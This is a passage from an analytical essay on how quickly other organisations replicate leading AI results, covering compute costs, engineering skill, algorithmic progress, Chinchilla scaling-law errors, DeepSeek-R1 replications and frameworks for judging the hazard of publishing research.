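DeepSeek itself may have benefited in this way. According to Scientific American, the company said that R1's success did not depend on training it on rivals' output. But the company also acknowledges that the web pages used to train R1's base model contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. It says it did not add them on purpose, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

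In its defence, DeepSeek cites an experiment in which it applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba had released that model in August 2024, a month before o1-preview, so its training text could not have included o1's reasoning. After the reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own post-trained version. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning without examples from o1. It doesn't rule out help from older OpenAI models, and it leaves largely open how much R1 gained from the answers in its own training text. Because the method worked on a model with 7 billion parameters that already specialised in mathematics, size alone doesn't explain DeepSeek's failure with small models.

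Suspicions of distillation have continued in 2026. An Epoch newsletter in April discussed whether Chinese and open-weight developers can keep up with the leaders through distillation, and The Decoder suggests that it may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. That is plausible, since a student model learns little about tasks that its teacher refuses or was never asked to do, but a low score isn't proof of how Moonshot trained the model. To the extent that followers rely on distillation, their short lags don't show that they know how to build such a model without a leader to learn from.

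Some labs that seemed to follow OpenAI were already doing similar research. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* describes R1 together with Kimi k1.5, a Moonshot model from about the same time that also learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Two companies could hardly have started from nothing in September 2024 and both finished by January. The four months between o1-preview and R1 therefore measure OpenAI's lead in research that others had already begun. Similarly, DeepMind had been building large models before it heard of GPT-3.

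The same pattern appears among the leading American companies over an even shorter period. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, and Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks later. The three models score 155.3, 155.9 and 156.6 in Epoch's index. None of these companies could have studied another's new model and trained one to match it in two weeks. They may have learned from earlier models, published work and staff who changed employers, but each must have had most of what it needed before the others released their new models.

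## Was it computing power, skill or ideas that held followers back?

The companies that caught up within months already had most of what they needed. Cottier also asked what had kept other organisations from building a model like GPT-3. He thought the main obstacle was access to computing power, followed by engineering expertise. He gave ideas little weight because he thought a follower needed no major new insight once OpenAI had published its paper.

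### The case for computing power

Every organisation that Cottier found had built such a model had roughly $1 million to $10 million to spend on computing. The training text cost at most a tenth as much. He estimates that computing made up 87 percent of the combined cost of computing and salaries, with a 90 percent interval of 64 to 98 percent.

The small salary share is a poor measure of how scarce the engineers were. It counts their pay for a project of about three months but not the years they spent learning the work. An employer may be unable to find such people at the usual salary. Good engineers also reduce the computing bill, but that saving doesn't appear in a comparison of the two bills. Cottier himself warns that talent can be the main bottleneck even when salaries are a small part of the cost.

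Cottier's evidence on expertise comes mostly from people who had trained large models. One researcher told him that universities struggled to hire engineers to write the software, because doctoral students don't learn or get credit for spreading a training run over many machines. The researcher also thought a newcomer would need enough computing power for several attempts, since the first would probably fail. Cottier noticed, too, that only laboratories with teams of ten or more had succeeded. BLOOM may be an exception, since its engineering group had only about three people, though a few dozen worked on the model's design.

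This evidence doesn't separate a shortage of computing power from a shortage of skill very well, because organisations with $10 million for computing usually had engineers too. The causes of some failures are also unclear. Huawei and its partners trained PanGu-α on too little text, but Cottier thought it about equally likely that they ran out of money, ran out of time or hit a fault they couldn't fix.

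Sponsored projects are more informative, because free computing removes the shortage of computing power but not the shortage of skill. EleutherAI spent nothing on computing for GPT-NeoX-20B. Google had lent the group TPUs, but not enough to train a model of GPT-3's size. CoreWeave, which was just starting to sell cloud computing, then lent the group GPUs as a way to test the hardware. CoreWeave's budget and a shortage of chips kept the model smaller than GPT-3. Sid Black, the model's main developer, estimated a 40 to 50 percent chance that the team had enough skill to train one of GPT-3's size. Cottier thought this was overconfident, but his own estimate was still above 20 percent.

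BigScience received computing worth about €3 million from GENCI and CNRS, two French state research agencies. Tsinghua University trained GLM-130B on 768 GPUs provided by Zhipu.AI (now Z.ai), a start-up that also sent people to help test the model. Both groups finished models not far from GPT-3's size.

These cases support Cottier's ranking, since two of the three groups completed a very large model once sponsors gave them enough chips. But the groups were hardly typical. EleutherAI and BigScience both had experience with smaller models, and the sponsors presumably chose groups they expected to succeed.

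### Skill as a multiplier on money

Cottier also worked out how skill and money can replace each other. In his model, the computing budget B for a project is

B = K × Q × C × D / U

Here Q is the compute used in the final training run, and C is the list price of a unit of compute on a chip running at full theoretical speed. D is the share of the list price that the team pays, and U is the hardware utilisation. K is a multiplier that covers trials and failures, so K = 2 means the team uses as much compute on everything else as on the final run.

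GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs, or 314 million petaFLOPs (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ FLOPs). In 2022 Google Cloud's list price for A100 chips came to about $0.0026 per petaFLOP, so

Q × C = 314 million × $0.0026 ≈ $816,000

A team with $1 million therefore needs U / (K × D) to be at least 0.82, while a team with $10 million needs only 0.08. The table shows Cottier's three hypothetical teams and what each would have to spend.

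| Team | U | K | D | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory with its own chips | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | $1.0 million |
| Start-up whose four engineers each have a year's experience with large models | 0.4 | 4 | 0.35 | $2.9 million |
| Four people with two years' experience between them, renting chips for a year | 0.3 | 5 | 0.63 | $8.6 million |

The least practised team pays nearly nine times as much as the leading laboratory. Trial and error accounts for a factor of 2.5, the discount for 2.1 and utilisation for 1.7. The discount depends more on owning a data centre than on skill, so skill alone accounts for a factor of about four.

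The values of K are largely guesses. One industry researcher told Cottier that trials might use as much compute as the final run, or ten times as much if the team was learning from scratch. Cottier assumed that OpenAI and Meta used three times the compute of the final run in total, so his estimate of the GPT-3 project's full cost also depends on this guess. EleutherAI used only a third of its compute for GPT-NeoX-20B on preliminary work, which makes K about 1.5, lower than he assumed for a leading laboratory. But the team had learned a lot from its earlier models, so a low K may only mean that a team made its mistakes in an earlier project.

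Published utilisation figures vary less than his examples. EleutherAI reached 38 percent, and Meta reached 47 percent on OPT-175B, but these figures cover only the time when the chips were working. If we include the time lost to crashes and to work that Meta's engineers threw away, OPT-175B's utilisation falls to between 25 and 28 percent. The engineers' skill probably affected how much time they lost more than it affected how fast the chips ran.

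Chips have become cheaper since 2022. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for the Nvidia H800, which has a theoretical speed of about 990 trillion FLOPs a second with 16-bit numbers. That comes to

C × D = $2 / (0.99 × 3,600) ≈ $0.00056 per petaFLOP

A practised team with OPT's 47 percent and K = 2 could then train GPT-3 for about $750,000. A less practised one with EleutherAI's 38 percent and K = 5 would need about $2.3 million. Cottier estimates that if both also used DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law, they could match GPT-3 with about 15 billion parameters and a third of the compute. That would lower their costs to roughly $250,000 and $780,000. For a team that rents its chips, cheaper hardware and the published scaling law each cut the cost by about two-thirds.

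In these calculations, skill makes about as much proportional difference as either of those changes, but it saves more money on larger projects. For a model that needs ten times GPT-3's compute, the practised team would spend $7.5 million and the other team $23 million, before any saving from Chinchilla. At that scale, an experienced engineer can be worth a very high salary.

Cottier admits that the model is crude and that utilisation doesn't rise steadily with experience. A more serious problem is that enough money can always replace skill in this formula. Until BigScience found out what was wrong with its 104-billion-parameter trial model, more computing power would only have produced more failed runs. K has no upper limit for a group that can't find such a fault.

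### How fast do better methods cut the bill?

Chinchilla is an example of what researchers call algorithmic progress, a fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The name is a little misleading because part of the fall comes from better training text. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for language models had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, or 22,000-fold in total. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many benchmarks on a single scale and got higher but broadly consistent estimates.

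MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher rate, 16-fold to 60-fold a year. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Its analyst grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, the analyst found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and measured how fast the compute fell over time.

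If chip prices stay the same, a follower would pay about $33 million at Ho's rate to train a model that cost $100 million a year earlier. MIRI's analyst expects about a 20-fold improvement over the next year, which would reduce the cost to about $5 million.

But MIRI's data are very noisy. The slopes for single scores range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and some of them fit only two or three models. The figure of 60 is an average that the analyst weighted by judgement, while 16 is the median. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, had produced the result. The analyst removed both and still got 44-fold and 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the point. Other objections remained, including that developers may have tuned later models harder to the benchmarks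 and that reasoning models move some of the computation from training to use. Even so, the critic forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the next year.

The rates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho's team covered only pretraining, whereas MIRI's figure includes post-training and what followers gain from distillation, which doesn't help the leader in the same way. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that estimates can agree even when they measure different things. Three well-known estimates lie between threefold and fourfold a year, but two concern the cost of training a model and one the cost of running it.

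The methods are also weak. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates for pretraining whose error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. One of the writer's own earlier papers wrongly assumed that all laboratories were equally efficient at any given time, and a critic, Parker Whitfill, showed that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The writer's best guess for all of training is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. MIRI's rate is probably more relevant to a follower than Ho's, but it would be unwise to rely on anything more exact than "several-fold a year".

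### Large clusters gain more from ideas

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find which ideas could account for a 22,000-fold gain. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed without them. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together, including the change from an older design to the transformer, gave only 7.9.

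They then trained both designs at several sizes. The older one, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), processes text one token after another. In both designs the loss falls with compute towards a floor L₀, but at different rates:

LSTM: L − L₀ = a × C⁻ᵅ  transformer: L − L₀ = b × C⁻ᵝ

C here is the compute of a training run. The transformer can match an LSTM trained with compute C while using only C / f, where

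f = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

Gundlach and colleagues found that β was larger than α, so f grows with C. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss and 29-fold at a lower one. When they extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the advantage reached 352-fold. Chinchilla's scaling law added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes accounted for 88 percent of the total 3,360-fold gain.

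The largest model had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM results have to be extrapolated over five orders of magnitude. If the pattern holds, though, a published idea is worth far more to a reader with a large cluster. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a reader with only 10¹⁶ FLOPs, a decade of better algorithms may have given about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give from cheaper chips.

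A reader with few chips may not be able to tell which ideas are good. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, reports that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, which failed on its two smallest models, fits this pattern.

### How much of the progress was public?

Google published the transformer in 2017 and DeepMind published Chinchilla in 2022, so on these figures the ideas behind most of the measured progress were available to everyone. But Gundlach and colleagues could test only ideas they knew about. Their 3,360-fold gain is 6.5 times smaller than Ho's 22,000-fold gain, and they suggest the gap may come from better data, better tokenisers (the programs that cut text into tokens), many small innovations or errors in their own extrapolation. Withheld methods could also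 contribute to the gap.

Patel and Han (2026) measured more directly what an outsider can get from public material in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models with published recipes from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2's to Ai2's OLMo 2, on public collections of text from the same years. The oldest collection was OpenWebText, the Brown students' copy of GPT-2's training data. With 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the newest text was worth a factor of 12.0 and the newest recipe a factor of 3.7.

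Changing both gave 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, far less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two factors would give. At Ho's rate of threefold a year, progress would have been about 730-fold. Patel and Han attribute the gap to their small models, their choice of recipes and their fairly easy tests, so the gap does not measure what the laboratories withhold. They also did not try synthetic text (text written by other models), which the laboratories use widely.

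Their result for data agrees with *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025), which compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's newer Qwen3. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Llama 2 probably contains more information about obscure web content, such as old forum posts, but benchmarks don't measure this. Some of the gain therefore comes from choosing training text that suits the benchmarks. Developers also withhold a lot about how they select data, so a follower can probably copy less of this progress than of the progress in model design.

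Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on the models themselves mattered little. Much of that work made larger training runs possible by keeping them stable or fitting them into memory. This benefit doesn't show up when researchers compare small models that would have trained successfully anyway. BigScience's embedding normalisation, for example, might have shown almost no benefit in such a comparison.

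### At the frontier and below it

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for signs of private know-how in the scores of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

where y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, after allowing for lucky guesses. A developer whose term is v does as well as a typical small developer with 10^(v/0.79) times the compute. Microsoft's term is 1.41, which makes it about 60 times as efficient. DeepSeek's is 0.28, or about twice.

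Differences between developers explain about 14 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 32 percent for compute. These differences cover anything a company does consistently better, including its data and its use of larger models as teachers. Microsoft's high figure probably reflects its small Phi models, trained on a lot of synthetic text. OpenAI's estimated advantage is about tenfold, but the margin of error is so wide that it may have had none. Models from the same company also differ greatly. Among the main developers, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, even after allowing for who made it and when. Evidently, a team with the company's know-how can't count on a good result every time.

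Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. From Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in their last, the score rose from 30 to 85 percent and compute rose about 5,000-fold. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, so the researchers used an outside guess. When they left out models that depended on such guesses, compute was still the largest factor. Their analysis excludes reasoning models, so the result may not hold for the newest systems.

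At lower levels of performance, efficiency mattered more. Among the main developers, the compute needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold in about two years, and private techniques contributed about as much to this drop as progress shared across the field.

Cottier's ranking therefore applies best to a company that wants to match the newest models. A company satisfied with matching an older model needs less computing power every year, but its need for people who can complete a training run probably falls more slowly. In late 2022 Cottier guessed that about 100 more organisations would build a model like GPT-3 by August 2024 if they used Chinchilla's cheaper training recipe and there were no shortage of talent. Allowing for the shortage, he cut the number to 20. By his figures, most of the organisations that could afford the chips would have lacked the skill. By that August they no longer needed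 it, because anyone could download the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a much better model than GPT-3.

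## When is the idea the hard part, and when is the execution?

Cottier ranked ideas last among the obstacles to building a model like GPT-3, but for some other results, the idea is almost all that someone trying to reproduce them lacks. A result is idea-limited if the idea is hard to think of but easy to carry out once known, and execution-limited if the idea is already known or easy to state but carrying it out takes scarce skill, data or computing power.

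The following formula gives a rough test. It is an illustration made up for the purpose, not an established measure:

time saved = D + E₀ − Eₚ

D is the time an actor would need to find the idea unaided. E₀ is the time the actor would then need to carry it out without the paper, and Eₚ is the time needed with the paper.

Suppose an idea takes 24 months to find and one month to carry out, or two weeks with the paper. The paper saves

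24 + 1 − 0.5 = 24.5 months

Now suppose the idea takes one month to find, while carrying it out takes 24 months without the paper and 18 with it. The paper saves

1 + 24 − 18 = 7 months

Each project would take 25 months without a paper. A reader of the first paper can finish in two weeks, but a reader of the second still has a year and a half of work left and may run out of money or patience.

All three times depend on the reader. A laboratory that already has the idea saves nothing on D. A fraudster who could never train GPT-3, even with the paper, saves no time at all. A paper can even slow readers down by misleading them. Several developers followed OpenAI's scaling law and trained models that were too large for the amount of training text.

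### Results that a reader can use at once

In chain-of-thought prompting, the hard part was almost entirely the idea. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put worked solutions into a prompt's examples so that the model would write out its own steps before answering. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM solved 57 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, up from 18 percent with ordinary examples. By then OpenAI had offered GPT-3 to customers for about a year and a half, and any of them could have tried the same thing in an afternoon.

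Anyone who read the paper could use the method that day. But it helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, so the reader needed access to a model that someone else had spent millions of dollars training.

DeepMind's 2022 scaling law is a formula, which a reader can copy even more easily than a prompt. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find it, the largest with over 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best balance between model size and text in three ways. One compared the training curves of models of fixed sizes, and another varied the size within nine fixed budgets and looked for the lowest loss. For the third, they fitted an equation to all the results:

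L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L₀ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text exactly. The second term is the extra loss from using too small a model, and the third is from training on too little text. The paper gives L₀ = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Cottier used this equation to work out how cheaply someone could match GPT-3. With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, GPT-3's predicted loss is

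1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 ≈ 2.00

Most of the avoidable loss came from the shortage of text, so a developer could shrink the model a lot and make up for it with more text. Cottier looked for the smallest amount of compute that would give the same loss, and arrived at 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens:

1.69 + 0.14 + 0.17 ≈ 2.00

This model would need 6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion ≈ 1.05 × 10²³ FLOPs, a third of what OpenAI used. Anyone with the paper and a spreadsheet could have done this calculation in 2022, but DeepMind needed hundreds of training runs to find the formula.

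### An error in the formula

The equation turned out to be wrong in its details. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the third method. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered the results of about 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the paper's graphs. Their best fit was

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

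DeepMind's fitting program stopped too early because the team averaged a measure of error over all the models instead of adding it up. One of the lead authors later confirmed this. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the loss from too little text by about 13 percent for a typical run. The more exact figure was in comments in the paper's source file, where few readers would look. One published margin of error was so narrow that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated DeepMind would have needed some 600,000 training runs to justify it.

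A reader who took the published fit literally would have used about 70 tokens per parameter. DeepMind used 20 for its own model, Chinchilla, and its other two methods also pointed to about 20. Cottier's hypothetical model has 78 tokens per parameter because he relied on the faulty fit. Repeating his calculation with the corrected fit gives about 41 billion parameters, 0.78 trillion tokens and 61 percent of GPT-3's compute, so the scaling law would save about two-fifths of the compute instead of two-thirds.

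The simpler rule, to increase the model and the text in equal proportion at about 20 tokens per parameter, has held up better. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the model sizes DeepMind reported differ by up to 15 percent from those calculated from its own design tables, but the ratio is about 20 either way. The ratio is less certain for much larger runs. At 10²⁶ FLOPs, the corrected fit is compatible with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

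Meta put the idea into practice within a year. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models inspired by DeepMind's law. The version with 13 billion parameters was trained on a trillion tokens, using about a quarter of GPT-3's compute, and it beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, including five of seven tests of common-sense reasoning. Meta also used newer design features and different text, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the formula. Meta trained on more text than DeepMind's rule recommends because a small model costs less to run once trained.

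Even with DeepMind's law, Meta needed 2,048 A100 chips for about three weeks to train its largest LLaMA model. The law is much less useful to a reader with only a few chips. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's and DeepMind's laws give almost equally good models at the small scales OpenAI tested, and that DeepMind's advantage appears only in larger runs.

### Small copies of DeepSeek-R1

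Small groups reproduced the central effect of DeepSeek-R1 within days, although it had looked like a result that only a large laboratory could produce. DeepSeek published the paper on 20 January 2025. On 25 January, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, reported that a model with 7 billion parameters had learned to reason at length and check its own work through reinforcement learning on only 8,000 mathematics problems. They said they had done many of the experiments before R1 came out, so the five days between the two reports don't measure how long it took to get the result after reading the paper.

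At about the same time, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a model called TinyZero to play Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to combine a set of numbers into a target. A program can check each answer. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*, the model had 3 billion parameters and learned to search for solutions and verify them. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reported that the team claimed to have reproduced DeepSeek's chatbot. That description is much too strong, since TinyZero had learned one number game. The $30 cost in both headlines was the team's own figure, announced on social media rather than in a reviewed paper.

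Others soon turned the Countdown experiment into an online tutorial, *Mini-R1*, which takes readers through it step by step with free software. Hugging Face began a more ambitious project, Open-R1, which *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes as an attempt to rebuild DeepSeek's whole training process in public.

DeepSeek's scores were much harder to reproduce than the basic effect. A team from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, applied DeepSeek's published algorithm, GRPO, to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Their model scored 30 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, while DeepSeek had reached 47 percent with the same starting model. The team's paper, *DAPO* (17 March 2025), suggests that DeepSeek's paper had omitted critical details, and notes that other groups had similar trouble.

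The ByteDance team found several changes that together raised the score to 50, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. The largest gain, from 42 to 50, came last, when the team discarded every question the model had answered correctly in all 16 attempts or in none. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from such questions.

ByteDance also raised the upper clipping limit from the usual 0.2 to 0.28. At 0.2, a word that the model gives a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping takes effect, so the model rarely explores unlikely steps. DeepSeek had set a far higher limit when it trained R1, so ByteDance was probably rediscovering something DeepSeek already knew.

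The table compares scores on the 2024 AIME. The figures for Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork come from *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of the replications.

| Model | Starting point | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, first attempt | Qwen2.5-32B | 30 |
| DeepSeek's own experiment | Qwen2.5-32B | 47 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | 48.1 |
| ByteDance, with all changes | Qwen2.5-32B | 50 |
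| Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview | A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 |

DeepSeek had already done most of the work behind Skywork's apparent match with R1. It had released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models trained on R1's answers, and the one Skywork started from scored 72.6 before Skywork changed anything.

Some of the gains reported from the cheapest training runs may not have been real. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025) trained the smallest of DeepSeek's six models further on just four GPUs and reported gains of 10 to 15 percent on several mathematics tests. When *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) repeated the comparison, the improvement was not statistically significant. Of the similar models it tested, only DeepScaleR was clearly and consistently better than the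 model it started from. Two others improved on the 2024 AIME but not significantly on the 2025 one, which suggests their developers had tuned them to the older questions.

The R1 paper therefore contained an idea that a student could try in days and a harder recipe that took a strong industrial team about two months to match on a mid-sized model. D may also have been short for some readers, since Zeng and colleagues were already running similar experiments.

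### Toxic molecules on a screen

In one well-known case, a dangerous result was easy to produce on a computer but hard to reproduce outside it. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment at a small American company that used machine learning to look for new drugs. The company's model normally avoided molecules likely to be poisonous. For a conference on the security risks of new science, the researchers made it favour them instead. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules, including some known chemical warfare agents.

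The researchers wrote that the idea had never occurred to them before the conference invited them. So for someone who already had such a model, the idea was the missing part, and the paper made it public.

But a list of molecules does no harm by itself. The researchers made none of them, and their paper does not explain how to make them. That would require a trained chemist, a suitable laboratory and ingredients that governments control. The toxicity figures were also untested predictions.

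The time needed to make a molecule is part of both E₀ and Eₚ, so it cancels out in the formula. The paper could save a reader months on the design and still leave them years away from a weapon, or unable to make one at all. The time saved is therefore a poor measure of danger unless one also considers how much work remains.

### GPT-3 as an existence proof

Training a very large language model is the standard example of a result limited by execution. The idea behind GPT-3 was simply to train a larger model of the same kind on more text. But by Cottier's estimates, Meta spent about $6 million on computing to copy the model, including false starts.

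The GPT-3 paper does not seem to have shortened the work very much. Cottier estimates that OpenAI's project took 92 days, with a core team of 25 people, and that Meta's took 78 days, with 11. If OpenAI's time stands for E₀ and Meta's for Eₚ, the saving is

E₀ − Eₚ = 92 − 78 = 14 days

This is a crude comparison, since the two companies had different staff and Meta had newer chips and better public software. The chips and software should have made Meta faster even without the paper. Meta's smaller team suggests that it also saved labour, but some of that saving must have come from the software too.

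For a company with enough chips, the GPT-3 paper probably saved more time on D, by showing that the money was worth spending. Other laboratories already knew that larger models did better, but a researcher who had trained large models told Cottier that "it wasn't obviously clear to everyone that scale was the main ingredient". Shevlane reports that some researchers worried about AI risk thought the paper was more dangerous than the model, because it showed how much a developer could gain from scale alone.

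Cottier estimated how early GPT-3 was by asking when people in the field would have expected a model trained with that much compute. The average trend for large models pointed to June 2022, about two years after the real date. A version of the trend that allowed for unusually expensive models pointed to July 2020, only two months after it. The researcher's guess was that GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year earlier than they would have gone otherwise. Cottier gave the three estimates weights of 30, 50 and 20 percent:

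0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

His 90 percent interval runs from 5 to 17 months. The average combines widely different estimates from the methods, and another analyst could easily have weighted them differently.

An early result doesn't necessarily speed up rivals by the same amount. Cottier's best guess was that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger models by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. He could not tell whether they reacted to the paper, the publicity or inside knowledge from before the announcement, and DeepMind was already working on larger models. The evidence fits an effect of several months, but the low end of his range is close to no effect.

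The paper attracted less attention than one might expect. OpenAI had written it to avoid hype and discussed the model's weaknesses in it. Cottier found that interest rose sharply only later, when people with access to the model began posting examples of its writing on Twitter. Evidently, a demonstration can show that something is possible at least as well as a paper can. British physicists similarly learned of the TEA laser from a short magazine note.

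A developer that leaves out the recipe therefore denies outsiders only the saving from E₀ to Eₚ and any part of the idea they cannot guess from the product. To withhold the rest, it has to hide the result itself. OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper, partly out of concern about speeding up the field, but a staff member told Shevlane that "it's months, it doesn't really count."

If GPT-3 sped up well-funded rivals by about six months, it saved them far more time than the 14 days they might have saved on execution. For these rivals, the idea mattered more than the usual description of GPT-3 suggests. Everyone else was held back mostly by a shortage of chips and engineers, and knowing that the model worked did not help them build one.

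### How results become easier to use

Most results combine a hard idea with hard execution, and the balance changes over time. Cottier estimates that OpenAI's final training run cost $12 million and that Meta's, two years later, cost only $1.7 million, mainly because of better chips. Cheaper computing reduces the time and money needed for execution but does little to help anyone think of the idea.

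Suppose an idea takes 6 months to find, and a small team would need 24 months to execute it without the paper and 20 months with it, mostly because the team has to wait for affordable chips. If better computing and software then make execution ten times faster, the figures change as follows.

| | D | E₀ | Eₚ | Months saved | Share of total time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6 | 24 | 20 | 10 | 33 percent |
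| After | 6 | 2.4 | 2 | 6.4 | 76 percent |

The paper now saves fewer months, but the reader can finish in two months instead of 20. The result has become idea-limited, though the paper is unchanged. An author who judges a paper harmless because few people can afford to use it is therefore predicting that prices will stay high.

This happens faster for some results than for others. Developers keep spending more on their newest models, so matching those models remains expensive even as the price of each operation falls. Cheaper chips also don't make chemistry easier.

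Published weights can make execution easier much more suddenly than falling prices can. Zeng and colleagues succeeded with a model about the same size as one on which DeepSeek had failed. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had already trained heavily on mathematics and released publicly. Alibaba had paid for the expensive part, so a university group could do the rest with 8,000 problems.

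## How can the hazard of a particular paper be estimated?

The time a paper saves depends on who reads it, so anyone estimating its hazard has to consider the likely readers separately. Shevlane and Dafoe provide a framework for doing this, which compares how much a publication would help people who want to misuse a result with how much it would help the people trying to stop them.

### How a paper helps attackers and defenders

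An attacker has counterfactual possession of a result if it would learn the result even without the paper, either by discovering it independently or by hearing of it from other attackers. In that case publication adds little. Otherwise the effect of publication depends on the attacker's absorption capacity, which is its ability to understand and apply the paper.

Absorption depends partly on the text. Shevlane and Dafoe use "sufficiency" to mean how much of what an attacker needs is in the publication. In an extreme case, the paper contains everything. More often, the reader has to add money, equipment and further knowledge, including the know-how the paper leaves out. Attackers can also misuse defensive knowledge. For example, a forger who reads how a detector of machine-written text works can learn what to avoid.

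Defenders, too, may already know of a danger or be unable to use what they read. If there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology, a warning about it is redundant. Publication also protects people only if a remedy exists and they can afford to adopt it.

Software usually meets these conditions, because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically, but locks do not. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Owners' only simple and complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge fails the conditions even more clearly, because it doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

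Shevlane and Dafoe think AI research is often closer to locks than to software, because the weaknesses it exposes can be hard to fix. For example, people recognise a colleague by voice, and no company can patch that habit. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. They base this on a comparison of fields, without data on actual misuse. They also deliberately leave out the economic and scientific benefits of openness, so a paper could make misuse more likely and still be worth publishing. They suggest extending the framework to careless users, who might include a rival laboratory that cuts corners.

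### The Goldilocks zone

A paper makes the most difference to people who can apply its findings but could not have discovered them on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the Goldilocks zone.

The size of the zone depends on the result. It extends almost to the top if only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, and almost to the bottom if the result takes hardly any skill to apply, like ready-made code for breaking into a computer.

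A paper's idea, code and weights each help a different group. The GPT-3 paper was mostly useful to large laboratories, while BLOOM's weights were useful to people who could run such a model but would never have trained one.

### An invented example

Shevlane and Dafoe give no numbers, but their main factors fit into a short formula:

added risk = w × a × (1 − k)

Here w is the chance that an actor wants to do harm, a is the chance that it succeeds once it has the knowledge, and k is the chance that it would get the same knowledge within three years if the paper were not published. The formula gives the difference between the risk with the paper, w × a, and the risk without it, w × a × k.

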